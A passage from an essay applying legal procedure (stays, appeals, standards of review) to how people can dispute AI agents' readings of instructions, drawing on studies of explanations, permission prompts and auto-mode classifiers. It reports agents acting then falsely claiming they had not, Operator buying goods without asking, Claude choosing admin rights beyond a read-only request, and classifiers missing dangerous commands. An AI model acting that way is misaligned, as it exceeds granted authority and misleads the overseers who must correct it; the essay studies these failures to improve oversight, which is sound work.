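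Freiesleben and colleagues show that a counterfactual explanation may lead a person to dispute the wrong decision. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant, and the explanation shows that it would have approved an imaginary applicant almost identical to her. She objects that two people so alike should get the same answer. Even if she is right, the mistake could be approving the imaginary applicant, and her refusal could be correct. Sometimes the difference is justified, as when one applicant is 17 and the other is 18.

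They prove similar results for two other common methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME estimates which way each detail pushes the result in cases close to the person's own, and Anchors looks for conditions that keep the result the same. An applicant might learn from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That seems absurd, and if it is, the model makes an error somewhere near her case. But most models make such errors, and the decision to refuse her the loan may still be right.

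Huang and Grote are more concerned with who chooses the counterfactual, since many are true of any one decision. Their main example is Kyle Behm, a jobseeker with bipolar disorder whose rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. Perhaps he would have got a job with a better test score, more experience or a PhD. Only the counterfactual about the test helps him challenge the decision, but an employer could truthfully give him one of the others instead. Huang and Grote call this kind of selection "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

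A counterfactual that is useful for recourse is also usually a poor basis for challenging a decision. Recourse needs details the person can change, such as work experience, while a claim of discrimination typically concerns details they cannot change, such as race or age. Checking thoroughly for discrimination takes a lot of work because characteristics must also be tested in combination. A model might treat white applicants as a group and men as a group like everyone else, and still favour white men. With ten suspect characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

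Some mistakes rarely show up in counterfactuals. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records give the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. She would discover this from a counterfactual only if it happened to mention the ratio. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to about whether a counterfactual can ever be enough to dispute a decision. Huang and Grote think that a rejected candidate who learns she would have got an interview if she had been white can demand that the employer revoke the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside and ask only what would show that a decision was factually mistaken.

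If an agent says "I would have started at 7 if the detection threshold had been 5", Inguglia learns that the threshold mattered, but not whether it should have. A counterfactual about an improper influence would be far more useful to him. If he learned that the agent would have kept the 7 if the weak signals hadn't hurt its score, he would need no further argument to dispute the decision.

### Evidence that can reverse a reading

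Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that do justify reversing a decision.

One is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular person. Suppose the developer trains ten such models, and seven would refuse a loan while three would grant it. If refusal is correct, three of the ten are wrong, and if approval is correct, seven are. A model picked at random from such a set therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general,

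chance of error ≥ the smaller of the share that would approve and the share that would refuse

A principal can apply the same reasoning by giving an agent the instruction ten times. If the agent starts the range at 8 in seven runs and at 7 in three, and only one reading is correct, it was wrong in at least three of the ten runs.

People can also use a factual error as evidence against a decision. They can find one only if they can see the data behind the decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues also want them to be able to enter corrected values and see whether the result changes. An agent should therefore identify in its explanation the files and standing instructions it relied on, and their versions.

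The remaining kind is relevant evidence that the decision-maker never considered. If a professor accuses a student of cheating, the student can produce her drafts and notes, which may overturn the accusation even if it was reasonable on the original evidence. A principal often has this kind of evidence about an instruction, such as an earlier email or a purpose that the instruction did not mention. The last paragraph of the draft explanation is an invitation to share it.

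Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that providing all this costs money and may expose trade secrets, but they argue that European data-protection law may already entitle people to it. They assume that both sides want the right answer, and don't say who should supply the evidence when that isn't the case.

Huang and Grote start from that conflict and propose letting people ask the model their own counterfactual questions. Behm could then ask about the personality test instead of accepting the employer's choice of comparison. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who asks enough of them can copy the model or infer private information. People may also not know which factors to ask about, so the proposal includes case workers to help them.

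A principal can usually do the same with an agent by rerunning the task with different wording, which takes little effort and has no such limit. Anyone else affected by the result would need the principal's permission, and perhaps a case worker too.

### One true reason among several

Even an accurate explanation can leave a person no better off. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing under the rules of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone disqualifies it. When asked to explain the refusal, Google's Gemma-4-12B model wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would still be refused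 because of the home.

Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would turn the refusal into an approval while the person still asks for the same thing. He treats each reason for a refusal as the smallest set of facts that is enough to cause it. An explanation is recourse-valid only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. In the housing case, the assets are one reason and the home is the other, so an explanation that cites only the assets doesn't address the home. If two reasons both depend on the applicant's role in an organisation, an explanation that cites the role covers both. The requirement to cite a fact from every reason follows from a known result in logic, and he claims no new theory.

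He turned seven sets of rules into small programs and checked every possible combination of facts. Four sets control access to computer systems, and three determine who can receive US benefits.

| Rule system | Refusals | Refusals with two or more reasons | Share of these in which no single reason is enough (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, shared documents | 4,504 | 1,900 | 95 |
| Cedar, GitHub example | 336 | 16 | 0 |
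| Gatekeeper, allowed software sources | 448 | 192 | 100 |
| Gatekeeper, privileged software containers | 276 | 56 | 100 |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 3,108 | 2,176 | 95 |
| Federal student aid (Title IV) | 3,428 | 3,246 | 99.8 |
| Public housing (HUD) | 2,292 | 2,204 | 100 |

The GitHub rules are the exception because their reasons share a fact about the user's role. The table counts combinations of facts, not real applicants, so it does not show how many families are in this position.

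### Why checks for correctness miss the problem

Arunkumar V then collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models, ranging from small open models to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models explained 210 refusals with several reasons and 210 with one, but the larger models explained only those with several. Each model answered each prompt five times. The default prompt specified two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and the rule program tested whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal.

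He tested whether a check for correctness could pick out recourse-valid explanations, meaning those that would get the refusal reversed if the person acted on them. The check's score is the probability that it ranks a random valid explanation above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Checking whether explanations from small open models named a true reason scored 0.93 when a refusal had one reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models when it had several. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the person with another refusal.

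Language models that judged the explanations did slightly better than this check at judging correctness, but still not much better than chance. Three of them rated between 84% and 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and these ratings scored only 0.56 to 0.62. Scores were much higher when the models were asked whether the request would succeed after the person changed the facts mentioned. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, although Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67.

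Stronger models wrote better explanations. On refusals with several reasons, the five most advanced commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest open models. Four open models improved from 40–77% to 89–99% when they reasoned at length before answering. But when a refusal had four or more reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%.

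Asking three of the small models what the person should change hardly helped. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate for 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points, but also made the explanations longer, often with more irrelevant facts. Giving three small models a complete list of reasons from the rule program brought their average to 95%.

Even these figures are optimistic, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even if it doesn't suggest that change. When the same three models gave specific advice, following it as written succeeded only 17% to 21% of the time. In 86% of the housing refusals with several reasons, no advice could have helped, because facts the applicant could not change were enough to bar the application. Arunkumar V did not measure whether the models' responses included this information.

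The study is a single-author preprint. The rules are simplified, the applicants are imaginary, and a language model did nearly all the labelling of which facts each explanation cited. The author labelled 200 explanations himself and agreed with the model on 95% of the verdicts.

### Independent reasons for a reading

The study is about recourse after a refusal, but its logic also applies to disputes about readings. Suppose a principal tells an agent to delete old project folders, and the agent keeps one because someone edited it last week. The principal replies that an automatic backup made the edit, but the agent still keeps the folder because a colleague has access to it. The agent's first explanation was true, but the principal used the reply to dispute a reason that did not decide the matter alone. Similarly, someone who appeals a judgment and defeats only one of its two independent grounds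 normally still loses.

The failure rates from the housing case do not apply to agents' readings of instructions. Any one housing rule is enough to bar an applicant, whereas the considerations behind a reading often count only in combination. No program can calculate which reading of "SNR in [7, 50]" is correct. A principal can also overrule the agent, but a housing applicant cannot overrule HUD.

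An agent should still list every reason that would have been enough on its own for its reading, and say if there is only one. The draft explanation gives one reason for starting at 8 but doesn't rule out others. If the agent knows of no others, it should add a sentence such as "I have no other reason for starting at 8." The principal can test that sentence by answering the stated reason and running the task again. If the agent still starts at 8, it either had another reason or ignored the answer.

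### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation can give people everything they need to dispute a bad reading and still persuade them to accept it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) distinguishes overreliance (accepting a wrong answer from an AI system) from underreliance (rejecting a right one). A useful explanation has to reduce one without increasing the other.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject matter but usually could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the DeepSeek R1 model, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. They were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, and the other four also saw, respectively,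 R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, and arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the explanations after R1 had answered.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Correct judgments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
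| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. Participants who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones. Those who saw summaries accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones.

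The differences in how often the groups accepted wrong answers are small for a study of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point advantage of two-sided explanations over no explanation has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The two-sided format looks promising, but the study cannot show that it works.

Participants were poor judges of the explanations' value. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more than any other format, even though they accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found a trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged a larger share correctly when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%).

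Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, also found that people did not perform best with the format they preferred. They showed 50 participants GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and planted one error in some of the solutions. With a plain step-by-step solution, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. With the most popular format, which set out a plan before carrying it out, they found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and reported an error in 19.2% of the correct solutions. When the solution split the problem into smaller questions, they found the faulty step 90.5% of the time but raised the most false alarms (20.8%).

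Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the percentages are based on few judgments. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% match two mistakes in 26 judgments and five in 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 95.5% and 57.1%. The planted errors also differed between formats, since only two formats included errors in the factual problems.

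*Is That Clear?* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations can make people rely on a model more, while sources can help them reject its wrong answers. Both also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which is a serious drawback if the explanation is meant to start a dispute. The paper also describes other work in which questions designed to make people think about an answer helped them spot false claims.

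These results favour an explanation in which the agent quotes its source, gives its reasons in plain steps and also argues for the rival reading. The agent could end with a specific question, such as "Did you want to see where the search begins to fail?", which is easier to answer than an open invitation to comment. All of this is extrapolation, because none of the experiments tested explanations of how an agent read an instruction.

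The participants also differed from a principal, who knows better than the agent what the instruction was for. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and 61.5% with the two-sided explanation, though these groups were very small. A principal may likewise need only the quoted words and the two readings to spot a mistake. The agent's argument for its reading matters more to a colleague or an outside reviewer, who didn't write the instruction and has to decide what it meant.

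## Leaving time to object before the agent acts

An explanation that a principal can dispute is most useful before the agent acts. Courts often leave time between announcing a decision and enforcing it, and the losing side can use that time to ask a judge to delay enforcement. An agent that reads an instruction and acts on it in the same run leaves its principal no time to object unless the developer or principal builds in a pause.

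### Stays and interim orders

Enforcing a judgment is a separate step from deciding who won. In American federal courts, the winner of a money judgment generally has to wait thirty days before collecting. The loser can extend the pause during an appeal by posting a bond, which guarantees payment if the appeal fails. Other rulings, such as an order to stop doing something, normally take effect at once, and the loser has to ask a court for a stay to suspend them.

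In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a Cameroonian man seeking asylum asked to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation order. The Supreme Court told judges to give the most weight to two factors before granting a stay: how likely the applicant is to win, and whether he will suffer irreparable harm without the stay. Judges must also consider the public interest and how much the stay would harm others.

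The Court added that deportation is not always irreparable, because people who win their cases can come back. It relied on the government's brief, which described how the government helped them return. In 2012 the government told the Court it was not confident that this process had worked as consistently as the brief implied. Anyone who calls an action reversible should therefore check that somebody can reverse it in practice.

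Judges can also issue interim orders, which hold things in place before the court has decided the case. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner wrote the choice as a formula. A court should grant an interim injunction if

P × harm to the applicant without it > (1 − P) × harm to the other side with it

where P is the probability that the applicant will win the case. The judge compares the expected costs of two possible mistakes.

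These protections have gaps. Yates served his thirty days before his appeal ended. A convicted defendant who appeals normally has to start his sentence unless a judge finds, among other things, that the appeal raises a substantial question. A stay can also take away the time to object, as in *D.V.D.*, where the Supreme Court paused an order that gave people notice before deportation.

Even so, someone who asks for a stay knows about the ruling and can apply to a judge. Inguglia had neither advantage during the three and a half minutes of Claude Code's second run.

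### What the person sees before an agent acts

Developers have built several substitutes for the missing interval.

| Mechanism | What the person sees | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | A question, often with suggested answers | The agent waits |
| Plan approval | The steps the agent intends to take | The agent waits |
| Permission prompt | The command or file change the agent is about to make | The agent waits |
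| Draft | The finished email, order or document, not yet sent | Nothing goes out |
| Delayed execution | A notice that the action will happen at a set time, with a way to cancel it | The action happens |

Delayed execution is the closest to the thirty-day pause on money judgments, because the action goes ahead unless someone objects. It protects only people who see the notice in time.

Some of these mechanisms show the agent's reading much more clearly than others. Inguglia could have learned from a question or a plan that the signals would run from 8 to 48. A permission prompt might have shown him only a command to run a script, and he would have had to open the script to find the 8. A draft shows the result of a reading but not the alternative the agent passed over.

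Permission prompts are nevertheless a standard safeguard in coding agents. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* appeared, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away. Under the three common policies for OpenAI's Codex, it asks before any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to leave its sandbox (the restricted area in which it works), or never asks. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a user can respond to a prompt by approving the action once or approving that type of action for the rest of the session. A user who chooses the second option gives up the chance to object to later commands of that type, which they have not yet seen.

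Both companies also let an automated reviewer answer approval requests in the user's place. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that with OpenAI's version, Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. If Claude cannot make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

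An automated reviewer of this kind mainly checks for damage, and most misreadings are not dangerous. It would probably not have stopped a simulation that started at 8. But it can catch a misreading that gives the agent too much power. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch.

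### Acting first and noticing the problem later

A pause before acting helps only if the agent uses it. *AgentAbstain* tested whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and should refuse or ask about the other, which differs by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

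Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Gemini completed more of the tasks it should have carried out (90.5%, compared with 76.5% for Opus), but Opus held back more often on tasks it should not have carried out (79.0%, compared with 65.4% for Gemini). No model got more than 53.3% right on pairs with an ambiguous action, the category closest to a disputed reading.

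In one task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and book another. Seven models cancelled the first flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Checking the instructions and the available seats first would have taken almost no effort, and the user would still have had a flight while the agent asked what to do.

In many failures, the agent had information showing the problem and went ahead anyway. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures happened after a tool result had shown it. The models also refused about as often in tasks that called for changing something (63%) as in tasks that called only for a report (62%).

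In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent acted and then claimed that it had not. This failure was the rarest and the most misleading, because a principal who reads such a message has no reason to object. In another 17.8% of these runs, the agent held back without saying so, which did no harm but left the principal without a question to answer.

Language models wrote these artificial tasks, although three people who checked 100 pairs rated at least 94% of them well designed. Each tested model tried each task only once, and another model judged the replies. Several of the models now have successors.

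### What answers to agents' questions would gain

Huang and colleagues recorded when agents asked for clarification in AM-Bench, but nobody answered. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they took each run in which an agent asked and replaced its result with the same model and harness's average result on the fully specified task. In the table, success means finishing the task and respecting its restrictions. With full instructions, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time.

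| What the instruction lacked | Observed success (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Restrictions missing | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing and least when the restrictions were unclear or absent. Every run in the last row failed, so the whole gain of 3.2 points comes from runs in which the agent asked. If those runs would have succeeded at the usual rate of 76.5%, agents asked in only about 4% of runs (3.2 ÷ 76.5), even though the answers would have been valuable.

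Even 3.2 points may be too high, because the estimate assumes that any question recovers all the missing information. A user asked about file formats is unlikely to mention that one folder is off limits.

An agent can finish a task without knowing what it was forbidden to do, so nothing makes it stop and ask. Huang and colleagues advise users to state permitted operations and data access before anything else. A developer can also enforce some limits in the software, so they hold even if the agent never asks about them. The harness also affects how often agents ask. When instructions were unclear, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

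### How people use permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to an Anthropic article. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading. An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

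Over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have reduced the number missed from 116 to 110. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

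Anthropic ran this study of its own product while preparing to make auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The study also measured whether people notice danger, but not whether they notice a misread instruction, which may produce an ordinary command.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

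Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of them. Some of these users may only want a small change, so the figure doesn't mean that 39% of plans misread the request. But a plan is a better place to dispute a reading, because it describes the whole approach in words the user can compare with the request, and it appears once instead of dozens of times.

People can also object by interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

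Users' reasons for interrupting Claude Code partly support this. The most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, as someone disputing a reading would. Claude Code also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops) and sometimes to clarify a vague request (13%). Claude classified these reasons, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

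A user can interrupt an agent only if they are watching while it works. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds. A user can stop a long refactoring of code partway through, but an email is sent too quickly for anyone to stop it.

Permission prompts therefore delay an action, as a stay delays enforcement of a ruling, but they seldom lead to a real review. A stay is requested by someone who lost in court and wants to explain why the ruling is wrong, whereas a permission prompt goes to someone who wants the work to continue. The prompt also contains no argument against the action, and prompts arrive too often for that person to think much about each one.

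### Explaining an action before taking it

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose that an agent should explain how it understands a request before doing anything irreversible. Software explanations normally come after a decision, but an earlier one lets the user correct a misunderstanding or add a detail, as a human agent might check with a principal when the limits of the job are unclear.

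In their example, a user asks an agent to get a document to an office by 9 a.m. the next day and says it is urgent. The agent pays $150 for a courier and reports the price afterwards. The user would learn from an explanation that the agent chose this service because the request was urgent and had no price limit. If the explanation came before the booking, the user could set a limit.

The example contains a second problem, which Desai and Riedl do not discuss. The agent's message promises delivery before 10 a.m., an hour after the deadline. The explanation could bring up both points:

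> You asked for delivery by 9 a.m. and gave no price limit. The fastest service I found costs $150 and promises delivery by 10 a.m. Should I book it, or look for a courier who can deliver by 9?

An AI agent cannot ask about every choice, but agency law offers a way to identify the ones it may make alone. Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that a human agent has implied authority to do what he reasonably understands the task to require. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and wants delivery by 10 a.m., the agent may reasonably pick a $95 service over a $75 one that seems less reliable. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and may owe the principal the extra $50. A check before the purchase matters more with an AI agent, because it cannot owe money and so the threat of repayment does not restrain it.

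A developer's promise that an agent will ask before acting does not guarantee the user a chance to object. Desai and Riedl note that OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action, but it bought a *Washington Post* reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without consulting him. He learned of the purchase from his credit card company. Desai and Riedl also accept that confirming every action would frustrate users, and they leave open when an agent should ask.

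Nobody has tested the article's proposal. An explanation shown before the agent acts draws on the same limited attention as a permission prompt, and explanations can persuade people to accept mistakes. Such an explanation is more likely to work if it is rare and ends with a question that people can't answer by clicking "approve".

### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple rule can decide when to ask. Let p be the chance that the agent's reading is wrong, L the cost of acting on the wrong reading, and c the cost of interrupting the principal. The agent should ask when

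p × L > c

The numbers in this table are invented. They show losses in minutes of the principal's time. In this example, a question takes three minutes to read and answer, and the answer removes the risk.

| Action | p | L | p × L | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the simulated signals at 8 instead of 7 | 0.40 | 5 | 2 | No |
| Send an email to a client | 0.10 | 120 | 12 | Yes |
| Permanently delete a project folder | 0.05 | 600 | 30 | Yes |

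The agent is least sure of its reading in the first case, yet that is the only one where it should not ask. It should state its assumption and carry on, because another run would take five minutes of the principal's time but be needed only 40% of the time. That averages two minutes, less than the three a question takes. Confidence is a poor guide to whether to ask unless the agent also considers the consequences of a mistake, which the models in *AgentAbstain* apparently failed to do.

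Now suppose the principal examines only one prompt in ten and approves the others unread. The prompt about the folder then prevents an expected loss of 3 minutes instead of 30, and the one about the email prevents 1.2 instead of 12. Prompts also take less time, an average of 0.75 minutes each (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5) if approving one unread takes half a minute. Both prompts still pass the test, but 90% of the expected loss remains.

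The principal can use the same invented numbers to compare four ways of deleting the folder. The last assumes that restoring the folder from a recycle bin takes ten minutes and that the principal notices the mistake in time.

| Method | Expected loss | Average cost of the prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once without asking | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Ask, with one prompt in ten examined | 27 | 0.75 | 27.75 |
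| Ask, with every prompt examined | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Move to a recycle bin for thirty days without asking | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A delay works better here than a prompt that people rarely read, but it still depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. If the principal misses half of these mistakes, the expected loss in the last row rises from 0.5 to about 15 minutes, so the agent should also report what it moved and when the deletion becomes final.

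One in ten is close to the 13.6% Anthropic measured, although some testers may have read the command and failed to recognise the danger. The drop from 17% to 5% during a session means that an unnecessary prompt also makes people less likely to examine the next one. With 5% of prompts examined, the email prompt prevents 0.6 minutes of expected loss and takes slightly longer than that.

The rule also needs a sensible value of p. An agent that has not noticed a second reading will set p to zero and never ask. For high-stakes actions, the developer should set a minimum p based on the agent's past mistakes. If one reading in fifty has turned out wrong, p should be at least 0.02. If asking takes three minutes, the agent should then ask before any action whose misreading would waste more than 150 minutes (3 ÷ 0.02), however sure it is.

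The harms considered should include those to other people, as they do under the test in *Nken*, such as harm to the client who gets the wrong email. Posner's formula is a reminder that waiting can also do harm. For example, a document left unsent while the principal sleeps can miss its deadline.

### Which actions should wait

The rule gives different answers for four kinds of action:

- The agent can read files, look things up and work on a copy without asking. It should do these things first, so that it finds problems like the contradictory rebooking instructions while the original flight still exists.
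- It can take an action that the principal can cheaply reverse. If another reading would change the result, it should state its assumption.
- It should prepare emails, orders and deletions as drafts or delayed actions where it can. The delay has to be long enough for the person to see the notice, which may mean overnight.
- It should wait for an answer before an action that nobody can reverse and that could do serious harm, or one that exceeds a stated limit. An action that commits someone other than the principal usually belongs here too.

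Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to read each request properly. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions taken through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. Claude classified single actions to produce this estimate, and nearly half of them were in software engineering. An agent that handles a company's email would presumably take a higher share of irreversible actions.

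If nobody answers, the agent should finish any work that doesn't depend on the answer and leave the irreversible step undone. If waiting would do harm, as with the urgent document, the principal should say in advance what to do if no one replies. Without that instruction, the agent should choose the option that is easiest to correct later, such as booking a courier it can still cancel in the morning.

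## Hearing a complaint after the agent has acted

Pausing to ask before acting does not catch every misreading. Sometimes the agent doesn't notice that an instruction is unclear, the principal approves a prompt without reading it, or the action looks too small to ask about. The person affected then has to complain after the fact. In court, the usual way to do this is an appeal, which depends on several separate arrangements. A developer who tells users they can "appeal" an agent's readings has to provide all of those arrangements.

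### The parts of an appeal

| Part | In a US federal appeal | For an agent's reading today |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The court tells the parties its decision | The agent's report, if it mentions the reading |
| Standing (the right to bring a complaint) | Usually a party that lost | In practice, the principal |
| Record | The documents, exhibits and transcript from the trial court | Whatever logs someone kept |
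| Reviewer | Usually three judges who had no part in the decision | Usually the principal |
| Standard of review | The law sets one for each type of question | Usually none |
| Remedy | The court affirms, reverses, changes the judgment or sends the case back | Another run, or a repair by hand |

In most civil cases between private parties, the loser has thirty days after the judgment to file an appeal, and a convicted defendant has fourteen. Short deadlines are fair to people who know they have lost. The time to complain about an agent's reading should start only when the person affected could reasonably have found out about it. A colleague who used Claude Code's efficiency figure, for example, would have had no reason to compare the range in its manuscript with Inguglia's instruction.

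Courts mostly limit appeals to the parties because they are the people a judgment mostly binds. An agent's reading can easily affect someone outside the conversation, such as that colleague or a client who receives the wrong email. These people should be able to complain if they can show how the reading affected them, and they need to know whom to complain to. Riedl and Desai point out that agency law encourages human agents to disclose whom they act for, so that liability falls on the right party, and that computer scientists have largely overlooked this. An agent that writes to strangers should name its principal and give an address for complaints.

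The record should contain the instruction, the files the agent saw, its stated explanation and a log of its actions. Someone has to preserve this material as soon as a complaint arrives, since a developer may erase its own copy within thirty days. Appeals courts normally refuse evidence that the trial court never saw. The same limit makes sense when the complaint is about the agent's competence, because the agent could not have relied on an email nobody showed it, but it would be a bad limit when the question is what the principal wanted.

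### Fresh review and deferential review

Under fresh review, which lawyers call *de novo*, the reviewer decides the question as if nobody had decided it before. Under deferential review, the reviewer lets the decision stand unless it was unreasonable or clearly mistaken.

American appeals courts use both, often in the same case. They review the meaning of a statute from scratch, so the Supreme Court in *Yates* owed no deference to the lower courts' view of "tangible object". They defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses and the appeals court has only a transcript. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court held that when the evidence permits two views, the trial judge's choice between them cannot be clear error.

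Under that rule, principals would lose most complaints about an agent's reading of their instructions. "SNR in [7, 50]" permits two readings, so a deferential reviewer would uphold the agent's choice, whether it was Claude Code's 8 or Codex's 7.

Courts sometimes defer to someone else's reading of a text. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), a company objected to an arbitrator's interpretation of its contract. Justice Kagan wrote for the Court that "the arbitrator's construction holds, however good, bad, or ugly", because the parties had agreed to let him interpret it. For forty years federal courts also accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must interpret statutes themselves and that agencies have no special competence in resolving unclear ones.

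An agent has a weak claim to deference on any of these grounds. A reviewer can look at the same files and tool results as the agent, and the principal usually knows more than the agent about the instruction's purpose. Most principals also assign a task without agreeing to accept the agent's reading of their words. Deference saves reviewers' time, which matters in a court with thousands of appeals, but a principal can review one reading in minutes.

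Some choices belong to the agent, such as which courier to use within the principal's price limit and deadline. Agency law's test of implied authority applies to the agent's conduct, and it is deferential because the result depends only on what the agent could reasonably have understood when it acted.

A complaint therefore needs two rulings. First, the reviewer should decide afresh what the instruction meant, using any evidence available, and change the result if the agent got it wrong. Second, the reviewer should decide whether the agent's reading was reasonable, with some deference to the agent and using only the record as it stood when the agent acted. The second ruling helps determine whether to trust the agent with similar work and whether anyone owes compensation. Inguglia could then say, without contradicting himself, that starting at 8 was a reasonable reading but the wrong one.

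In a fresh review, the agent's explanation can persuade the person who is supposed to check it. The reviewer can reduce this risk by writing down their own interpretation of the instruction before reading the explanation.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In the year to 30 September 2025, federal appeals courts reversed 7.9% of the appeals they decided on the merits, according to U.S. Courts. The rate was 11.5% in civil cases between private parties, excluding prisoners' petitions, and 7.5% in criminal cases. These rates cover only rulings that were appealed and decided on the merits, so they don't show that trial judges are right more than nine times in ten.

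The figure depends heavily on what it includes. All the rates in this table come from the same official counts and exclude requests that start in the appeals court.

| Appeals included | Reversed | Total | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on the merits (the official rate) | 1,711 | 21,710 | 7.9 |
| Only those the court affirmed or reversed | 1,711 | 16,342 | 10.5 |
| All that ended, with or without a decision on the merits | 1,711 | 36,989 | 4.6 |
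| Decided on the merits, without criminal appeals in Washington, D.C. | 1,558 | 21,534 | 7.2 |

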